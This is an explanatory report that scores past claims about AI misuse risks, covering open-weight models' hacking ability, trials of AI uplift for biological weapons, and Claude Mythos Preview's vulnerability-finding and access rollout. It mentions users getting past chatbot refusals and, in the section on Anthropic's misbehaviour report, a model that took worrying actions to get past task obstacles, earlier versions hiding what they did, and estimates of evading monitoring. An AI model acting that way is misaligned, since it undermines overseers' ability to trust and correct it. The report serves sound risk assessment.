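In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it had tried to make safer by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

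The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The score would have risen by 57 percentage points without the cuts but rose by 48 with them, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so by its figures hackers could already download a model that did better on this test than K3.1 Pro.

Removing knowledge is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill. But material about hacking is widely available, and K3.1 Pro is already a strong programmer. A test like OpenAI's, with hacking skills trained back in, would show how much protection the removal provides. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement is a launch post rather than a technical report. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so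 outsiders can now run that test.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote that such models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

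Other measurements give different lags.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
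| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score as each open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. R1 had been 130 days behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based its estimate of the gap on METR's measurements of task length.

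*How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private questions, which suggests that some open-weight models do better on tests their developers could prepare for. On hacking, Barry combined several benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while the developer cited by the chairmen compared one ability. The estimates fall on both sides of six months, so they neither support nor refute the chairmen's claim.

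A six-month lag can still be dangerous if the ability is dangerous enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. By contrast, every open-weight model in Fang and colleagues' 2024 tests failed to exploit any of the 15 software flaws.

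### Scores

Undated claims from the debate about Llama are first scored as of March 2025, two years after the model leaked in March 2023. Scores for the later models are provisional.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak will bring loads of personalised spam and phishing | Ladish | March 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | AI wrote about half of spam by April 2025, but nobody knows with which models |
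| Someone may find a dangerous ability in a widely distributed model | Clark | March 2023 | Not borne out so far | Borne out late | GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in 2026 |
| The cost of writing is not what limits influence operations | Narayanan and Kapoor | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Campaigns with cheap AI text mostly reached small audiences |
| The same might be true of spam | Narayanan and Kapoor | March 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Personalised emails get more clicks, but the effect on losses is unknown |
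| Spammers and cybercriminals will adopt Llama | Blumenthal and Hawley | June 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Uncensored versions of Llama in criminal services |
| Developers can respond to abuse better with closed models | Blumenthal and Hawley | June 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | OpenAI's bans; xAI's restrictions on Grok |
| Open-weight models add little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws | Kapoor and colleagues | February 2024 | Borne out | Borne out for models of that time | Fang and colleagues: open-weight models exploited none of 15 flaws |
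| Open image generators add considerable risk of sexual images made without consent | Kapoor and colleagues | February 2024 | Borne out | Borne out | Documented cases; safeguards easy to remove |
| R1 blocks almost no harmful requests | Cisco | January 2025 | Due January 2027 | Borne out | US government tests of a newer version |
| Current DeepSeek models are not literally dangerous | Amodei | February 2025 | Due January 2027 | Cannot be scored | Private use leaves few traces |
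| gpt-oss does not substantially advance what open-weight models can do | OpenAI | August 2025 | Due August 2027 | Borne out | Epoch AI's index, which measures general ability |
| Removing hacking data limits misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October 2026 | Due October 2028 | Cannot be scored | Weights public for only a month |
| Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking | House chairmen | November 2026 | Due 2028 | Cannot be scored | Estimates range from five to seven months |

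## Biological weapons warnings of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered biology as well as hacking. Biology was the first field in which OpenAI and Anthropic tightened safeguards because of what a new model might do. They feared that a chatbot could guide someone with little scientific training through making a biological weapon.

### A harm with almost no track record

Biological attacks are very rare, unlike fraud and cheating, which happen often enough to count. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years used a biological weapon, or about 0.017%. These 36 attacks killed 0.25 people on average, and the median death toll was zero. None was the kind of attack people fear from AI, one that kills many thousands, so there is no base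 rate against which to measure an increase in such attacks.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

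If both figures are right, AI makes such an epidemic five times as likely. Even then, the probability of three years without one would be about 96%, compared with 99% at the lower risk. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The absence of an attack since 2023 is therefore very weak evidence for or against either the warnings or the reassurances.

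Claims about capability and uplift are easier to check, though researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They use written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks instead, each of which leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to do.

### Two warnings from 2023

Experts had tested GPT-4 for help with biological weapons before its release. In June 2023, three months after the release, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a similar test in public. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of students without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals,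 and the third met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that once someone credibly identified a pandemic agent, language models would make it accessible to many people, including some with almost no laboratory experience. They did not think anyone had credibly identified one yet. They judged that one of the four pathogens was inaccessible to non-scientists and that the others were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately. They also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

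The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject, but it could not measure uplift because every group had chatbots and none used only a search engine for comparison. The students also made nothing and had already heard experts discuss the risk of deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise and published it because they found the results worrying.

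On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate that the company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study how AI could help people make biological weapons (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that models could already supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

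Amodei described the findings only at a "very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check the extrapolation. The press also simplified the warning. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he predicted malicious actors could use AI to help develop biological weapons within two or three years, but left out his condition about safeguards. The reported prediction is also easier to fulfil, because "help" could mean much less than supplying every missing piece.

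### The trials of January 2024

Two trials published in January 2024 compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Mouton and colleagues ran one at RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI ran the other.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students |
| Time | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
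| Task | Write a plan for an attack | Answer questions on five stages of making a threat |
| Average change with AI | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale |

RAND's teams played attackers in four scenarios. In each, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which penalises a plan that is strong on one measure and weak on the other. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37.

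The teams without AI averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64). With only four teams in one group and eight in the other, the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the average score by about 1.2 points to raising it by about 0.8. Scores varied more with the team than with access to a chatbot, and every plan had serious flaws.

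One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues later added a team skilled at getting round them. That team earned the highest score, but the researchers attributed its success in biology to careful reading of academic papers. Its plan also did not go through a round of discussion in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average.

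Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but warned that this might not hold for later models. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack by non-state groups. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) thought this overstated the result, since the trial had tested only whether people could write a plan.

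OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy from GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used ordinary GPT-4, and some lost time trying to get round its safeguards, so their smaller gain doesn't show that novices benefit less.

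None of the differences was statistically significant at the threshold OpenAI used. There were 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks for two groups), and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce two or three apparent effects, so OpenAI applied a stricter one. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at that measure.

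Each half of each group had only 25 people, enough to detect only very large effects. OpenAI noted that the usual statistical standards are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be much worse. It also found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected. Since attacks are still rare, it thought attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information.

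### What the developers' thresholds mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, set four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that OpenAI would not release a model rated "high" until safeguards had lowered its rating to "medium". OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" for biological and related weapons. Anthropic's policy instead sets capability thresholds tied to numbered safety levels.

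| Threshold | Ability that puts a model there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "medium" (2023) | Gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat |
| OpenAI, "high" (2023) | Lets someone with basic training make a known threat, or an expert develop a new one |
| OpenAI, "high" (from April 2025) | Gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat |
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon |

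The main difference between "medium" and "high" is that a "medium" model helps experts, while a "high" model helps people who have only taken an introductory biology course. The second group is far larger, and experts could do much of the work without AI. OpenAI's revised threshold also compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can be rated "high" even if a rival's model already offers the same help. The rating therefore doesn't measure marginal risk.

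Developers write these definitions, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework does not strictly require the company to test for any risk, and lets the chief executive decide whether to test.

Within ten months, the two companies moved from reassurance about novices to precautions against them.

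| Date | Model | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers | "Medium": it can help experts plan, but not enable non-experts to make a threat |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports | "Medium", but "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out that they were needed |
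| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer | Treated as "high", though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was |

OpenAI based its reassurance about o1 on the argument that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. Five months later, the company expected its models to cross the "high" threshold soon.

### Why "cannot rule out" differs from "can"

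Anthropic had shown that its earlier models could not help a novice make a biological weapon. It announced that it could not show this for Claude Opus 4, but it did not say that the model could give such help. OpenAI took a similar position on ChatGPT agent.

The difference comes from how the tests work. Many of them cover knowledge that a weapon maker would need. A model that fails them is probably not much use, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because its user would still need materials, equipment, skill and time. As models improve, they pass tests that earlier models failed, and developers then have to find harder tests or assume that the new models are dangerous.

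In one of Anthropic's own trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The difference was large, but the groups were small and the participants only wrote plans. The result made it unreasonable to confidently call the model safe, but it didn't show that a novice could acquire a weapon.

Other developers still rely on small planning trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either the company's new model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3. This is a good comparison for marginal risk because anyone can already download Kimi K3. But the results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

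### Models against virologists

In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 expert virologists. The designers reported that virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

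o3 did better than most experts on these problems, but it still got more than half the questions wrong. A novice might lose a week's work by following bad advice that an expert might recognise and ignore. The test measured whether o3 could answer questions about laboratory work, not whether it could pass on the skill to do it, so the article's headline overstates the result.

The result also came much sooner than specialists had expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so in April 2025. The experts had estimated that this would raise the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. They thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could together lower it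 to about 0.4%.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests are now too easy to provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

People can use some of this knowledge when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they must sometimes have failed to ask for the right answer or to accept it.

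### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no teachers.

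*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The models' safety filters were off, so blocked answers do not explain the result.

The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

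So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, that chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. An earlier trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no significant difference, but it was far too small to be conclusive.

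The result surprised many experts, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The 77 included "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median prediction | Success without AI | Success with AI |
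|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Specialists had expected models to pass a virology test later than they did and to help novices in the lab more than they did. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

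### How much protection bench skill gives

Sceptics often argue that laboratory work, not information, is the main obstacle. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to do something.

SecureBio's scientists think the tacit knowledge barrier is overrated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that basic techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They note that 7,500 students, some still in high school, enter a competition each year to engineer living things.

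Someone secretly making a weapon would have no teacher, unlike most of those students. Active Site's novices had none either, and more than half of those without AI still learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. This supports Jia and colleagues on individual techniques. The sceptics have the better case on combining techniques, since hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, even with materials and equipment provided.

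Some of the failures that looked like a lack of bench skill were due to bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the AI group's chats and notebooks for one core task. The task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. An earlier count found that 56 of the 60 people who got that far had chosen correctly, but only 29 used the right materials and approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% that the earlier count implied.

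Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, although novices would still have to carry out the models' advice. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial.

Experts may benefit more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than without it, though none was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a trial of experts doing the laboratory work itself with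 AI.

RAND researchers have reached different conclusions at different times. Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). Their evidence was a set of examples, which can show that a model gives correct guidance but not how often someone who follows it would succeed.

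More recent tests of models alone also had mixed results. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models gave better answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete one design task from beginning to end.

### Documented attempts

There is no public record of a biological attack in which a language model gave essential help. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research the company considered risky (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

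These cases show that the concern is not purely hypothetical, but the users were scientists, while most of the warnings were about novices. Anthropic's threat report, like others, would miss anyone using an open-weight model at home, and a failed attempt might never become public.

### Scores

This report gives undated claims about 2023 models their first score as of March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. Scores for 2025 claims that are not yet due, including those about deep research, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, are provisional.

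The period covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Developers added safeguards, but the forecast can still be tested because it was about what models would be able to do, and researchers can test models with the safeguards switched off. Such tests have not shown that a model can supply every missing piece. However, Amodei spoke of a risk rather than a certainty, so these results don't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

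| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models will make pandemic agents widely accessible once someone credibly identifies them | Soice and colleagues | June 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | The condition has not been met |
| Without safeguards, AI may supply all the missing knowledge in two to three years | Amodei | July 2023 | Not borne out so far (July 2026) | Not borne out so far | Faulty advice in mid-2025; trouble with a full design task in 2026 |
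| Planning a biological attack is beyond the models of summer 2023 | Mouton and colleagues | January 2024 | Borne out | Borne out | Much stronger models still gave faulty advice in 2025 |
| GPT-4 gives at most mild uplift | OpenAI | January 2024 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | The trial could detect only very large effects |
| Laboratory access and expertise hold attackers back more than information does | OpenAI | January 2024 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | In Active Site's trial, both bad advice and bench work caused failures |
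| o1 can help experts plan how to make a known threat | OpenAI | September 2024 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | No independent trial of experts with o1 |
| o1 does not enable non-experts to make a threat | OpenAI | September 2024 | Borne out | Borne out | Hong and colleagues: no significant gain, even with stronger models |
| Models will not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030 | Median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Early 2025 | Contradicted (April 2025) | Contradicted | o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
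| Models will soon give novices meaningful help in making a known threat | OpenAI, on deep research | February 2025 | Due February 2027 | Not borne out so far (provisional) | Modest gains at the bench in 2025; no published laboratory trial of 2026 models |
| AI is spreading expert-level virology skills | AI Frontiers headline | April 2025 | Due April 2027 | Not borne out so far (provisional) | Models passed a written test, but few novices completed the laboratory tasks |
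| Claude Opus 4 may significantly help people with basic technical training | Anthropic | May 2025 | Due May 2027 | Not borne out so far (provisional) | It was among the models in Active Site's trial, which could have missed a moderate effect |
| ChatGPT agent may meaningfully help novices | OpenAI | July 2025 | Due July 2027 | Cannot be scored (provisional) | No public laboratory trial of it |
| About 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | Median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey | 2025 | Contradicted (February 2026) | Contradicted | 5.2% did |
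| Models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons | Brent and McKelvey | 2025 | Due 2027 | Cannot be scored (provisional) | Examples only; nobody can safely test the whole process |

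## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to offer to the public. OpenAI could only imagine how people might misuse GPT-2 when it held that model back in 2019, but Anthropic had test results in which Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model could exploit flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

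### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview needed only a few weeks to find "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic concluded that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the developers had already repaired:

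- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem
- a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine

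For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same code and so confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. The hashes do not show how serious the flaws are.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

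Anthropic warned that it would "not be long" before hacking abilities like Mythos Preview's spread, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not say how many more attacks it expected, or by when.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that catastrophic risks remained low. The two statements are compatible because the conclusion covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and the automation of AI research, but not hacking. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the company to withhold the model.

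### The separate report on misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, covers the danger that the model might do harm on its own initiative. Anthropic was most concerned that a model used heavily by an organisation, with little supervision, could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to try this and how likely an attempt was to get past Anthropic's monitoring and security. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

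Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic did not think the model had dangerous goals of its own. But the model sometimes took worrying actions to get past obstacles in a task, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they were doing. Its skill at hacking also made it better at getting around restrictions.

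Anthropic based part of its reassurance on experience with earlier models. It argued that it would have seen warning signs if models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had been pursuing dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large.

Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but thought more capable models would require a higher standard of work. In the system card, it warned that without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems.

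### Replies to the announcement

Some commentators supported the restriction. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Gary Marcus thought the announcement was overblown for three reasons. Anthropic had tested attacks on Firefox with one of the browser's main protections switched off, cheaper open-weight models could identify some of the same flaws, and Mythos Preview's general ability was not far above the existing trend. In a column, the computer scientist Cal Newport also doubted that the model was the break with the past that the headlines described.

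The first reason is a fair criticism of one of Anthropic's tests, but it does not apply to the Linux example, where the model gained complete control. Anthropic disagreed with the third reason. It reported that the model's gains were above the previous trend, though it did not think AI had sped up the company's research enough to explain them.

The second reason was the most damaging if true, because withholding a model achieves little when a cheap one can do the same work. The security company AISLE had picked out the code containing some of Anthropic's published examples and shown it to small models, which recovered much of the same analysis. Finding a flaw in a whole program is harder. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that recognises the flaw when shown that function, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones, would report about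 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. To reproduce Anthropic's result, a cheap model would have to search the whole program and sort real flaws from false ones.

In an analysis on 20 May, Reuters called the early fears overstated. Six weeks was too short to judge a warning about what would happen once other developers had such models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently, starting with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

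Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

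AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens and found the model was still making progress at that limit. Anthropic later planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

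Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-run network. Nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's, and it is better supported because AISI designed the tests and doesn't sell the model.

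OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on expert-level challenges and had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few attempts, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

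AISI then repeated the simulations with a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May it reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. After about a month, the first results were therefore out of date and understated the danger.

### Forecasts about other developers

On 13 April Fortune quoted a forecast that China would have an equivalent model in five or six months, between mid-September and mid-October. If "equivalent" refers to hacking, the forecast was right according to the House chairmen's evidence on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Barry's longer estimate of the lag would mean that China got there slightly later than forecast.

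In June Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months "many other AI companies" would have models of this class and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The earliest date in that range has only just passed, and so far two or three companies have such models, which is too few to call "many". OpenAI had already matched Mythos Preview by AISI's measure, and Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, has done so in at least one ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also strong at hacking, but no published test compares it directly with Mythos Preview.

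### How access widened

Anthropic's stated aim was to limit such abilities to a small group only until it could block the models' most dangerous outputs, and then to release models of this class widely.

| Date | Who had access |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 50 organisations, for defensive work with Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations |
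| August 2026 | The public, to Fable 5 with safeguards; invited users, to Mythos 5 |
| October 2026 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access levels, with weaker filters |

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the August arrangement. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closely related, but Fable 5 came with filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The US government also issued an export control directive that suspended all access to both models for a time.

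When Anthropic added the 150 organisations in June, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 within about two months. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic accepted more risk than it had planned to in June. The misuse record up to August favours the first explanation but covers only a short period.

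### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. This count supports the April claim about the model's ability, though it comes from Anthropic and its partners.

The number of publicly recorded software flaws also surged. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 by the middle of that month, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI in general. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

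Because the share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and one exploited flaw can affect a single company or thousands. Even so, the figures do not support the view that AI is uncovering only flaws that attackers ignore.

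Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. In November 2026 VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, developers had fixed about 4% of the flaws. The ledger may undercount repairs, since companies that scan their own software can fix it without telling Anthropic. But the open-source projects on the ledger often depend on a few volunteers, who must check each report before they can act on it.

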